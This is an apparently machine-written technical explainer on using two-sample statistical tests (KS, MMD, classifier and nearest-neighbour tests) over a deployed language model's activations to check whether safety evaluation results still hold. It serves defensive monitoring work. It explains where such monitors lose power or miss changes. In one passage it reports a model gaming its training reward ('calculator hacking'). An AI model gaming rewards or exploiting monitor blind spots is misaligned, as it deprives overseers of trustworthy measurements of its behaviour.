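# Two-sample tests on a deployed model's activations as a check on whether evaluation results still apply

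## What the test compares and what an evaluation result claims

Developers evaluate an AI model before release by giving it a fixed set of inputs and scoring its outputs. After release, users and other programs send the model requests, known as live traffic, which may differ from the evaluation inputs. One proposed way to check for a difference is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The operator records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processes a reference set of inputs, records them again for live requests, and tests whether the two sets differ. If they do, the evaluation results may no longer apply to the model in use.

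In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views on such checks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drawing on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They found that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use, and they listed detecting drift (change after release) among the open challenges.

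### What a result covers

An evaluation result is a rate or score measured on a fixed set of inputs, such as the share of answers that are correct or harmful. Suppose an operator runs a chat assistant on 3,000 evaluation prompts and finds no harmful answers. The true rate could still be above zero. If every prompt has the same probability *p* of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same rule to the sizes of existing safety benchmarks. Finding no harmful output in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, and finding none in 2,100 gives 0.14%.

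Even a simple count has to specify what is being counted. In an evaluation of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts on which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This result counts prompts, but users receive individual responses, and Kaur points out that the share of harmful responses among the 1,640 can't be calculated from the published figures.

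The rate may cover only the exact questions in a test or the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) calls performance on the first benchmark accuracy and performance on the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the questions in the test are only a sample of that population. When NIST compared 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

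Applying the result to live traffic requires a further inference, because users may ask questions unlike those in the benchmark. An evaluation result *transfers* if the same quantity, measured on live traffic, lies within a stated margin of the result. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, for example, the operator's result of zero transfers if at most 0.1% of live answers are harmful. The upper bound from the 3,000 prompts does not establish this, for a reason Kaur gives. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to all inputs of a certain kind and no others, and that kind almost never appears in the evaluation but makes up nearly all of live traffic. The evaluation will probably find no harmful answers, even though nearly every live answer will be harmful. Without an assumption that links the two distributions, an evaluation that finds no harmful answers puts no upper limit on the live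 rate.

Evaluators often deliberately use prompts that differ from ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safety scores on prompts that the company built around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Such a set is good for comparing models on hard cases but isn't meant to estimate how often users get a bad answer.

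Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat the conditions of use as part of what an evaluation result claims. They discuss automated driving, where a safety record from particular roads and weather applies only to those conditions, and extending it to others requires more evidence. The conditions are harder to specify for an open-ended chat assistant. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a 2026 paper, argues that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce future ones. A two-sample test has the same limit because it compares only requests that have already arrived, and later requests may differ.

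Operators can sometimes measure transfer directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, took the opening parts of real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. Graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each would occur in deployment. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real traffic. For GPT-5.4, most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. This method requires access to real conversations and a grader for every kind of failure, and operators get the answer only after release.

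### Covariate shift and concept shift

An evaluation result can stop applying in two ways, and comparing activations helps with only one of them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The paper covers models that predict clinical outcomes and excludes language models, but its definitions apply to them too. In these definitions, *x* is an input and *y* is the outcome, which here is whether the answer is harmful or correct.

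In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while the relation *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Suppose the chat assistant never answers short questions harmfully but gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests that contain a long document. All 3,000 evaluation prompts were short. Then the operator adds a file-upload button, and requests with long documents rise to 30% of traffic. The live rate of harmful answers is now 0.3%, three times the upper bound from the evaluation, although the model responds to any given request exactly as before.

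In concept shift, which Dolin and colleagues call concept drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input now leads to a different outcome. For example, suppose users ask an assistant how much notice a landlord must give, and it answers correctly until the law changes in January. In February the model performs the same computation on the same question and gives the same answer, which is now wrong. A test on the model's internals cannot detect this change because the computation is the same as before.

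### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the activations at a chosen layer as one vector of *d* numbers per token. In the operator's chat assistant, *d* is 4,096.

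Comparing activations has some practical advantages over comparing the texts themselves. A five-word question and a forty-page contract each yield one vector of 4,096 numbers, once the operator has chosen which token's activations to use or decided to average over tokens. Obtaining the vectors also takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them to produce its answer. Kramár and colleagues give this as the reason that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, need so much less computation than a second language model reading every request. Google DeepMind now uses such probes in Gemini to detect misuse.

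In theory, the main reason to compare activations is that they reflect what the model extracts from its input and uses to produce the answer. Two requests that ask for the same thing with different spelling may produce similar activations, while a change of topic changes them a lot. A difference in activations is therefore more likely to matter for behaviour than a difference in word counts.

That expectation is reasonable, but it has exceptions in both directions. Activations also encode language, length and format, which may have no bearing on harm. And a summary can lose information. In *Failing Loudly*, a study of shift detection on image classifiers, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) noted that many inputs can map to the same compressed representation, so the inputs could change while the distribution of representations stays the same. They thought this very unlikely unless someone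 arranges it deliberately, and they did not offer their method as a defence against attackers.

### The procedure

Rabanser and colleagues detect shift by reducing each input to a representation, running a two-sample test on the representations, and using the result to decide whether the inputs have shifted. Applied to the chat assistant's activations, this procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a layer and a token position. Kramár and colleagues read a layer from the middle of the model. *SHIFT-JEV*, a 2026 monitoring system for decisions made by language models, averages the final layer over the tokens that describe the situation and leaves out the tokens that list the options, so a change in the options does not move the vector. Averaging has a cost in long inputs: twenty unusual tokens among two thousand supply only 1% of the mean.

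2. Store the reference activations. The operator runs the 3,000 evaluation prompts through the assistant and keeps one vector for each, about 12.3 million numbers, or 25 megabytes at two bytes per number. This is the reference sample. It has to come from the same version of the model, with the same standing instructions, as the live vectors. Otherwise the activations will differ even if users send exactly the evaluation prompts.

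3. Collect a window of live activations. The operator uses windows of 1,000 requests and computes the vectors in the same way.

4. Compute a statistic, a single number that tends to grow with the difference between the samples. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on one number per input and uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works on whole vectors and uses their pairwise similarities.

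5. Compare the statistic with a threshold. The threshold marks how large the statistic can get by chance, and the operator can find it by running the monitor on data with no shift.

6. Act on an alarm. Staff might read some of the new requests, or repeat the evaluation on a recent sample. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a cheaper variant: train a classifier to tell live inputs from reference inputs, label the live inputs that it separates most confidently, and measure the model's accuracy on those.

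Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied two-sample tests to four classifiers that flag unsafe text. The main monitor used a KS test to compare the classifiers' output scores on a fixed reference sample with their scores on the latest 100 or 200 inputs. In a smaller, separate evaluation, Leong applied MMD to vectors from the layer before the output. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without any shift and took the 97th percentile of the largest statistics they produced. The shifted inputs were mostly harmful prompts, compared against a harmless reference. As Leong states, the experiment therefore measured how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not any loss of accuracy.

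### False alarms and power

Two samples from the same source usually differ by chance. If an operator took two windows of 1,000 requests from a stable stream of users, one might contain more cooking questions than the other. The test's null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution and any difference between them is due to chance. If the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the operator rejects the null hypothesis and treats the distributions as different.

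The false alarm rate is how often a test reports a difference when there is none. At 5% per window, about one window in twenty will set off an alarm when nothing has changed. A monitor that runs for months needs a stricter standard, and the rate means little unless its unit is given. *SHIFT-JEV* sets its alarms by simulation so that at most 5% of unshifted streams trigger one at any point, which is a much harder target than 5% of windows.

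A test's power is how often it reports a difference of a given size when there is one. More data raises power, but a higher threshold lowers it, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to accept more missed changes. Dolin and colleagues add that power can fall as the number of dimensions rises, which is a concern when there are 4,096 dimensions. Power depends most on the size of the change. If a new and dangerous use of the assistant accounts for ten requests in a window of 1,000, the other 990 look the same as before, and the test statistic may barely move.

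A statistic under the threshold means only that the test has failed to reject the null hypothesis. Dolin and colleagues write in their formal account of the decision that the tester accepts it. That wording is common but too strong, because the statistic also stays under the threshold when a real change is too small for the test to detect. The absence of an alarm is therefore not enough by itself to show that the evaluation still holds.

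### Input change, error change and transfer

An operator who asks whether "something has changed" may be asking whether the distribution of inputs has changed, whether the model's error rate has changed, or whether the evaluation still applies. The activation test addresses only the first question, and only indirectly, because it can detect only those input differences that the activations at the chosen layer and token position preserve.

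Dolin and colleagues test inputs and errors separately, each with its own null hypothesis. For inputs, the null hypothesis is that the distributions before and after release are equal. For errors, it is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ. The test for errors needs outcomes that someone has checked, and it needs many of them when failures are rare. At a harmful-answer rate of 0.3%, a window of 1,000 requests contains three harmful answers on average, and someone who judges all 1,000 answers still has a 5% chance of finding none. The activation test is appealing largely because it doesn't require anyone to judge answers.

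A model's activations often shift while the evaluation result still applies. For example, when students return from holiday, homework questions may double, which shifts the activations but leaves the rate of harmful answers unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign.

Errors can also change for reasons that have little to do with the inputs. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, a way of gaming the reward used in training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2 on live traffic. When they broke the forecast errors down by source, most of the largest ones came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error,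 due to changes in the conversations themselves, would have been a factor of about 2.5. They measured transfer and did not test activations, but a monitor that reads the vector at the end of the user's message would probably miss such a mismatch, because the model uses the tools only afterwards.

Whether an evaluation result still applies depends on the margin and on how close the result was to the live rate at launch. A result of zero harmful answers with a margin of 0.1 percentage points still applies if the live rate quadruples from 0.02% to 0.08%. Conversely, a score on deliberately hard prompts like those in the Astra card can be a poor estimate of the live rate even when nothing has changed. If the operator uses those prompts as the reference sample, the test may well raise an alarm on the first day. If the operator uses the first month of live traffic instead, the monitor may raise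 no alarm for a year, and the score will be as poor an estimate as it was at launch.

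## How the tests work and how much shift they can detect in activations

The operator of the chat assistant has 3,000 reference vectors and a window of 1,000 live ones, each with 4,096 coordinates. Besides the KS test and MMD, the operator can use a classifier-based test, which trains a small model to tell the two samples apart. At these sample sizes, all three can usually detect a change that affects most requests. A new kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic is much harder to detect, partly because only about 10 of the 1,000 live vectors would come from such requests, whichever layer the operator tests.

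### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

For a single coordinate of the activation vector, *F*(*z*) is the share of reference vectors whose value is at most *z*, and *G*(*z*) is the same share among the live vectors. The KS statistic *D* is the largest gap between *F*(*z*) and *G*(*z*) over all values of *z*. If 62% of the reference vectors but only 55% of the live vectors have a value of at most 0.4, then *D* is at least 0.07.

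With *n* reference vectors and *m* live ones, the operator raises an alarm when

D > c(α) · √((n + m) / (nm)), where c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2))

and α is the false alarm rate. The formula is an approximation for large samples. At α = 5%, *c* is 1.358 and the threshold for 3,000 and 1,000 vectors is about 0.050, so a gap of 0.07 sets off an alarm.

That threshold is for one coordinate. If the operator tests all 4,096 coordinates at 5% each and nothing has changed, about 205 will raise an alarm on average. Rabanser and colleagues handle this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. For 4,096 coordinates, *c* rises to 2.450 and the threshold to about 0.089. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the coordinates are correlated. The number of vectors needed to detect a gap of a given size grows only with the logarithm of the number of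 tests, so testing 4,096 coordinates takes about 3.3 times as many vectors as testing one.

### New requests in a small share of traffic

Now suppose a share ε of live requests is of a new kind, while the rest still follow the reference distribution. On any coordinate, the true cumulative distribution of live requests is (1 − ε)*F* + ε*R*, where *F* is now the true cumulative distribution for reference inputs and *R* is the one for the new requests. This differs from *F* by ε(*R* − *F*). Since *R* and *F* both lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most ε, and it equals ε only if some value of the coordinate completely separates the new requests from the reference inputs.

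At ε = 1%, the true KS distance is therefore at most 0.01, a fifth of the single-coordinate threshold. The observed *D* varies by chance, but an alarm is only slightly more likely than with no change. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 takes about 37,000 vectors in each sample, and lowering it to 0.001, to match a share of 0.1%, takes about 3.7 million.

Collecting more live traffic lowers the threshold only so far. As *m* grows, (*n* + *m*)/(*nm*) approaches 1/*n*, so with 3,000 reference prompts the threshold never drops below 0.025 for one coordinate, or 0.045 for all 4,096. The evaluation set is too small for the operator to reliably detect a 1% use with this test, even with a year of traffic.

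The evidence for the new use may still be strong. Suppose the operator decided in advance to count requests of exactly this kind, and found ten in the live window and none among the reference prompts. If both samples had the same distribution, the probability of all ten falling in the live window would be about (1/4)^10, or one in a million. An operator who knows what to count can therefore detect the change from ten requests. The KS test instead checks for a difference anywhere in the distribution, and these ten requests create a gap of only about 0.01.

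### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD starts from a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that scores how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width γ sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. Rabanser and colleagues estimate the squared MMD between reference vectors *x* and live vectors *y* as

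MMD² = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a vector with itself. This is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the live sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. If both samples have the same distribution, vectors are on average as similar across samples as within them, and the estimate is close to zero. For the operator it takes about eight million pairwise comparisons.

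*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions of a certain smoothness, which the kernel determines. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so a large enough sample will reveal any difference.

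The sample size needed depends heavily on the width γ. If γ is too small, any two different vectors score close to 0, and if it is too large, they all score close to 1. A common rule, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between pairs of vectors, but it has no general justification. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) found that this rule gave the highest power for Gaussian distributions with different means, but that with a Laplace kernel, much larger widths did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

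MMD has no simple table of thresholds because its distribution under the null hypothesis depends on the data, so the standard solution is a permutation test. The operator pools all 4,000 vectors, shuffles them, labels the first 3,000 "reference" and the other 1,000 "live", and computes the MMD again. After 999 shuffles, the operator has 1,000 MMD values, including the original, and raises an alarm if the original is among the 50 largest. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) defines the threshold in general as the (1 − α) quantile of all the values, including the original.

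This works because, under the null hypothesis, the labels are arbitrary, so the original value is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled ones. As *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains, the false alarm rate stays at or below 5% for samples of any size if the vectors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Live requests that arrive in related groups can break this condition. Shuffling also takes time, although the operator can compute the similarities once and reuse them. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a variant that needs no shuffling and runs hundreds of times faster, but has less power by a factor of about √2.

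MMD also has trouble detecting a shift when only a small share of traffic is new. If that share is ε, the squared MMD is ε² times what it would be if all traffic were new. At 1%, the factor is one ten-thousandth.

### Classifier-based tests

A classifier that can tell live vectors from reference vectors better than chance is evidence that the distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test:

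1. Label the vectors of one sample 0 and those of the other 1, with the same number of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the distributions are the same, each held-out prediction has a probability of ½ of being correct. The number of correct predictions among *N* held-out vectors then follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy is roughly normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4*N*). If the operator uses 1,000 vectors from each sample and holds out half of the total, *N* is 1,000 and the threshold at a one-sided 5% level is an accuracy of about 0.526.

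For a classifier whose true accuracy is ½ + δ, Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power as

Φ( (δ√N − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − δ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. A held-out accuracy of 0.55 is only slightly better than guessing, but about 620 held-out vectors are enough to detect it with 80% power. With the operator's 1,000, the classifier needs a true accuracy of about 0.539.

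An accuracy of 0.539 is hard to reach when few of the requests are new. Even a perfect classifier can only guess on live requests that resemble the reference, so its accuracy is at most ½ + ε/2, where ε is the share of new requests in the window. Reaching 0.539 therefore requires a share of at least 8%. The table gives the number of vectors needed to detect smaller shares, assuming the new requests are completely distinct from the others. For the KS test, this is the number at which the threshold equals the largest distance the new requests can cause. For the classifier, it is the number needed for 80% power.

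| Share of new requests | KS, one coordinate: vectors per sample | KS, 4,096 coordinates: vectors per sample | Classifier: held-out vectors in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 370 | 1,200 | 620 |
| 1% | 37,000 | 120,000 | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 12 million | 6.2 million |

Real classifiers do worse than this because they have to learn the difference from limited data. The operator has only 1,000 training vectors with 4,096 coordinates each, so even a linear classifier can fit the training set perfectly by picking up accidental patterns. The held-out set guards against false alarms from these patterns, but learning them still lowers the classifier's accuracy and therefore the test's power. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a more flexible classifier finds more kinds of difference but needs more training data, which leaves fewer vectors for the test.

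Broad differences in topic are easier to detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers from different subject areas of a machine learning conference, using a small network with 20 hidden units. With 138 to 394 held-out examples, the test had a power of 1.00 for all five pairs of areas.

A classifier is also more useful after an alarm, because staff can start with the requests it most confidently labels as live. The KS test gives a coordinate number, which usually means little to a person, and MMD gives a single number for the whole window.

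### Power in high dimensions

Practitioners often assumed that MMD works well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues attribute this assumption partly to confusing estimation with testing. The error in estimating the MMD doesn't grow with the number of dimensions *d*, but testing whether the true value is zero gets harder as *d* increases.

Reddi and colleagues also object to the setup of earlier experiments. If one distribution is centred at the origin and the other is shifted by 1 in every coordinate, each added coordinate increases the total difference, so the test seems to keep its power as *d* grows. They instead keep the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant. This is a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. For Gaussians, keeping it constant means shifting one coordinate and adding others that have the same distribution on both sides. With the divergence fixed,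 the power of MMD fell as *d* grew, at every kernel width they tried.

Their calculation for Gaussians with standard deviation σ in each coordinate helps to explain the loss. With the width set at about the median distance,

MMD² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (e σ² (d + 2))

where Δ is the difference between the means. Going from 32 coordinates to 4,096 makes the squared MMD about 120 times smaller. The chance variation in the estimate also shrinks, but only in proportion to √*d*, which is a factor of about 11. The signal therefore becomes about 11 times weaker relative to the noise. If the width is much too small, the MMD shrinks exponentially with *d*.

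Other tests can't avoid this loss either. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, consider two Gaussians with the same known covariance and ask what power a test can guarantee when the direction of the difference is unknown. For small differences, with *n* vectors in each sample, the best possible guarantee is about

Φ( −z + nΨ² / √(8d) )

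where Ψ is the distance between the means in standard deviations and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate. The sample size has to grow with √*d* to keep the same power. That is a real cost, but a much smaller one than growth in proportion to *d*, which is typical when the aim is to learn an accurate classifier.

With 1,000 vectors in each sample, the fuller version of this formula gives the operator's test 80% power when the means differ by 0.68 standard deviations. A difference of 0.22 standard deviations is enough if the operator knows beforehand which 32 coordinates contain the whole difference, and 0.11 is enough if the operator knows its exact direction. Suppose a new kind of request lies five standard deviations from the average of the others. It moves the mean of the live sample by five standard deviations times its share of traffic. To be detected with 80% power, it would have to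 make up about 14% of traffic without prior knowledge of the difference, 4% if the 32 coordinates are known, and 2% if the direction is known.

Hotelling's test, the classical extension of the *t*-test to several coordinates, cannot be computed on the operator's data because it requires inverting an estimate of the full covariance matrix, and 4,000 vectors are too few to give an invertible matrix with 4,096 rows. The final version of *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) shows that Hotelling's test is as good as any when *d* is small relative to *n* but has low power when *d* is close to *n*. It also describes simpler statistics that still work in that case, such as one that uses only the variance of each coordinate and ignores correlations.

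### Correlated and very large coordinates

The formulas for Gaussians with independent coordinates are a rough guide at best, because the coordinates of activation vectors are correlated and differ greatly in scale.

Correlation between coordinates makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. If all 4,096 coordinates were copies of one another, the right threshold would be 0.050, but the Bonferroni threshold would still be 0.089. A permutation test on the largest of the 4,096 KS statistics avoids this. The operator shuffles whole vectors, which preserves the correlations, so the threshold is only as high as they require.

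In many language models, a few coordinates regularly take values far larger than the rest, which can hide shifts in the other coordinates from tests that use distances. In Kim and colleagues' formula for the power of a test on the plain squared distance between the two sample means, the noise term is proportional to √tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix and tr(Σ²) is the sum of its squared entries. For 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, √tr(Σ²) is 64. If one of them has a standard deviation of 100, √tr(Σ²) rises to about 10,000, and a shift in the other coordinates becomes about 156 times smaller relative to the noise.

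A Gaussian kernel has the same weakness, since the large coordinate dominates the distances between vectors and therefore the median distance that sets the kernel's width. The KS test is unaffected because it uses only the order of the values. For the other tests, the operator can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, computed from either separate data or the pooled sample. Computing it from the reference sample alone would treat the two samples differently, and the permutation test would no longer exactly guarantee its false-positive rate.

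Testing coordinates one at a time also misses changes in how they vary together. For example, one coordinate might be high when a request concerns chemicals, and another when the user asks for step-by-step instructions. In the evaluation set, 10% of prompts concern chemicals, 10% ask for instructions and 1% do both. In live traffic the first two figures are the same, but 8% of requests do both. If each coordinate is either high or low, with no values in between, neither coordinate's distribution has changed, so the true KS distance is zero for both. But harm may depend on the combination. MMD can in principle detect the change, and so can a suitable classifier. A KS test on the sum of the two coordinates would also work, since the KS distance for the sum is 0.07.

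Liu and colleagues built a harder example from nine clusters of points. The clusters have the same centres in both distributions, but they are round in one and stretched in various directions in the other. A Gaussian kernel can detect this difference in theory, but in practice it needs many samples because it treats every direction alike everywhere in the space.

### Reducing and learning the representation

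One remedy is to test fewer numbers. Principal components analysis finds the directions in which the reference vectors vary most, and Rabanser and colleagues use it to reduce images to 32 coordinates before testing. For the chat assistant, using 32 components lowers the corrected threshold of the KS test from 0.089 to 0.069. But the directions that vary most may not be the ones that change. Topic and language might account for most of the variance in the assistant's activations, while the intent to cause harm shows up in a direction that the analysis discards. The operator should also compute the components from data that are not used in the test, as Rabanser and colleagues did.

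Liu and colleagues learn the representation instead. They pass each vector through a neural network, apply a Gaussian kernel to the network's output, and multiply the result by a second Gaussian kernel on the original vectors. A small constant in the formula lets the combined kernel detect any difference, even one the network's output misses. They train the network to maximise the ratio of the squared MMD to its standard deviation, because this ratio largely determines power in large samples.

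The kernel has to be trained on one half of the data and the test run on the other half. Otherwise the kernel would fit accidental differences between the samples, and the permutation threshold would be too low. On the nine clusters, the learned kernel had higher power than the best Gaussian kernel.

Liu and colleagues also show that the classifier-based test is nearly a special case of MMD. If the kernel is ¼ when the classifier assigns both vectors to one particular sample and 0 otherwise, the MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and ½. Accuracy loses information because it counts a confident prediction the same as a borderline one. Their learned kernels use that information and had higher power in their experiments.

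Kim and colleagues quantified the loss of power for linear classifiers. When two Gaussians differ slightly in their means and *d* is comparable to *n*, a test based on accuracy has an efficiency of 1/√π (about 0.564) relative to the corresponding test on the means, so it needs about 1.77 times as many vectors for the same power. The accuracy test uses half of the data to train the classifier, and from the other half it uses only whether each vector was classified correctly.

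They prove that the power of a classifier-based test approaches 1 as the sample grows, in any number of dimensions, if the classifier's accuracy stays above chance by a fixed amount. When the relevant change is easy to specify and a powerful test for it exists, they recommend that test. They still recommend a flexible classifier when the data are plentiful and highly structured and the change is hard to specify.

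An operator worried about one known misuse can train a probe for it and run a KS test on the probe's score, which is a single number with a threshold of 0.050. That test has good power against the misuse it targets but may have none against others. An operator who wants to notice unforeseen uses has to search many directions at once, which requires larger samples.

### A nearest-neighbour test for text

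*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test for language data that treats the two samples differently. In the simplest version, the operator pools the samples, finds the nearest neighbour of each reference vector, and counts how often that neighbour is also a reference vector. If live traffic moves away from the reference, fewer live vectors lie close to the reference vectors, so the count rises. The general version counts several neighbours for each vector.

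Under the null hypothesis the labels are random, and the expected count is n(n − 1)/(n + m − 1) when the test uses one neighbour per vector. For the operator this is about 2,250 out of 3,000. Zakharov and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the variance, which depends on how often two vectors are each other's nearest neighbours and on how unevenly vectors serve as neighbours of others. They prove that, with large enough samples, the test detects any fixed difference between distributions that have densities.

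A small share of new requests is as hard to detect with this test as with the others. Suppose ten of 1,000 live requests are of a new kind and their vectors lie far from all the others. The reference vectors then have 990 live vectors nearby instead of 1,000, which raises the expected count by about six. Even in the most favourable case, that is only about half the count's standard deviation of about 12.

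Zakharov and colleagues compared ASK-NN with other tests on Gaussian data with up to 2,500 dimensions and 250 vectors in each sample. When the distributions differed in their means, MMD and Hotelling's test had the highest power. When they differed in variance, ASK-NN did best and MMD came second. An older nearest-neighbour test that treats both samples alike lost almost all its power.

They then compared abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, using vectors from a separate text encoder. ASK-NN detected the difference, but its false alarm rate could differ from the intended 5% when the threshold came from the large-sample formula. Setting the threshold by shuffling the labels, as in a permutation test, brought the rate close to 5% while the power stayed high. The permutation threshold is safer for activations because, as they note, real activations are correlated across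 tokens, uneven in scale and high-dimensional, all of which can make the formula inaccurate.

Their only experiment on a language model's own activations tested whether the statistic could detect hallucinations, meaning claims that the source material doesn't support. For each answer, they compared the activations at the answer's tokens with those at the prompt's tokens and used the statistic as a hallucination score. Across three datasets and two older 7-billion-parameter models, the score ranked a hallucinated answer above a faithful one 54% to 78% of the time, compared with 53% to 73% for MMD and 50% for guessing. The experiment compared tokens within each conversation, so it doesn't measure how well the test would detect a change in traffic.

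### Choosing the layer, token and pooling

A test on activations can detect only those differences between inputs that the model preserves. A model with fixed weights computes the same activations whenever it gets the same input. The probability that the activations fall in some set *A* is therefore the probability that the input produces activations in *A*. If the live and reference inputs have the same distribution, so do their activations.

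A shift in a model's inputs may not appear in its activations, because different inputs can lead to the same vector. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Every event among activations corresponds to an event among inputs, so the distance between the activations can't exceed the distance between the inputs. If 1% of requests are of a new kind, this distance is at most 0.01 at every layer.

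This holds only if "input" includes everything the model reads, such as standing instructions, earlier turns and retrieved documents. The model and its numerical precision also have to stay the same. An operator can check this by rerunning some of the stored reference prompts through the live system and comparing the new vectors with the old ones.

Activations contain no difference that the raw text lacks, but a difference can be easier to detect in them. For example, if the model represents the intent of a request along some direction, a test on activations may need far fewer examples than a test on the text to detect a change in intent.

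The same argument applies from one layer to the next. The activations of all tokens together can lose differences but never gain any. A single token's vector can gain them, though, because attention copies information into it from other tokens. In many chat systems, for example, every user message ends with the same marker. Before the first layer, the marker's vector is essentially the same for all requests, so a test on it would find nothing. Some layers later, the vector can contain information about the whole message.

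The last layer isn't necessarily best either. It mainly serves to predict the next token, so if the assistant begins most answers with the same few words, very different requests may have similar vectors there. Middle layers may preserve more of the topic and intent.

A common form of pooling averages the activations over all tokens. This avoids dependence on a single position but makes the result sensitive to length. Averages of long messages vary less than averages of short ones, so the spread of the vectors shrinks when users write longer messages on the same topics. Taking the maximum of each coordinate preserves the effect of a brief unusual passage that an average would dilute, but it is also sensitive to length because longer messages tend to have larger maxima. To see whether length explains an alarm, the operator can repeat the test on live and reference inputs of similar length.

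An operator who tries many combinations of layer and pooling method and reports the one with the largest difference will get too many false alarms. The operator can avoid this by choosing the combination beforehand, using shifts constructed for the purpose, or by testing every combination and correcting for the number of tests. With 30 layers and three kinds of pooling, the second option would require 368,640 KS tests instead of 4,096, and the Bonferroni threshold for the KS statistic would rise from 0.089 to 0.105.

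## What a test result implies about an evaluation

An alarm shows that live activations differ from reference activations, but the operator wants to know the rate of harmful answers. Connecting the two requires a theorem that limits how much a rate can change for a given distance between distributions. The most general such theorem uses the total variation distance, which nobody can reliably estimate from samples of activations. Theorems for distances that are easier to estimate require further assumptions.

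### The total variation bound

Let ℓ(*x*) be the probability that the assistant answers input *x* harmfully, or more generally the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1. Under covariate shift, ℓ is the same before and after release. If evaluation prompts have distribution *P* and live requests have distribution *Q*, then

live rate − evaluated rate = Σ ℓ(x) · (Q(x) − P(x))

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Inputs that are less common in live traffic add zero or a negative amount, so leaving them out can only raise the sum. For the others, ℓ(*x*) is at most 1, so the sum is at most *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*), where *A* is the set of inputs that are more common in live traffic. This is the total variation distance. The same argument covers a fall in the rate, so

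|live rate − evaluated rate| ≤ TV(P, Q)

In the running example, the rate of harmful answers in the evaluation is at most 0.1%. If a new kind of request makes up 1% of live traffic and the rest is unchanged, the distance is at most 0.01 and the live rate is at most 1.1%. The live rate would come very close to that limit if the assistant answered every new request harmfully. To guarantee that the rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, the distance would have to be at most 0.001.

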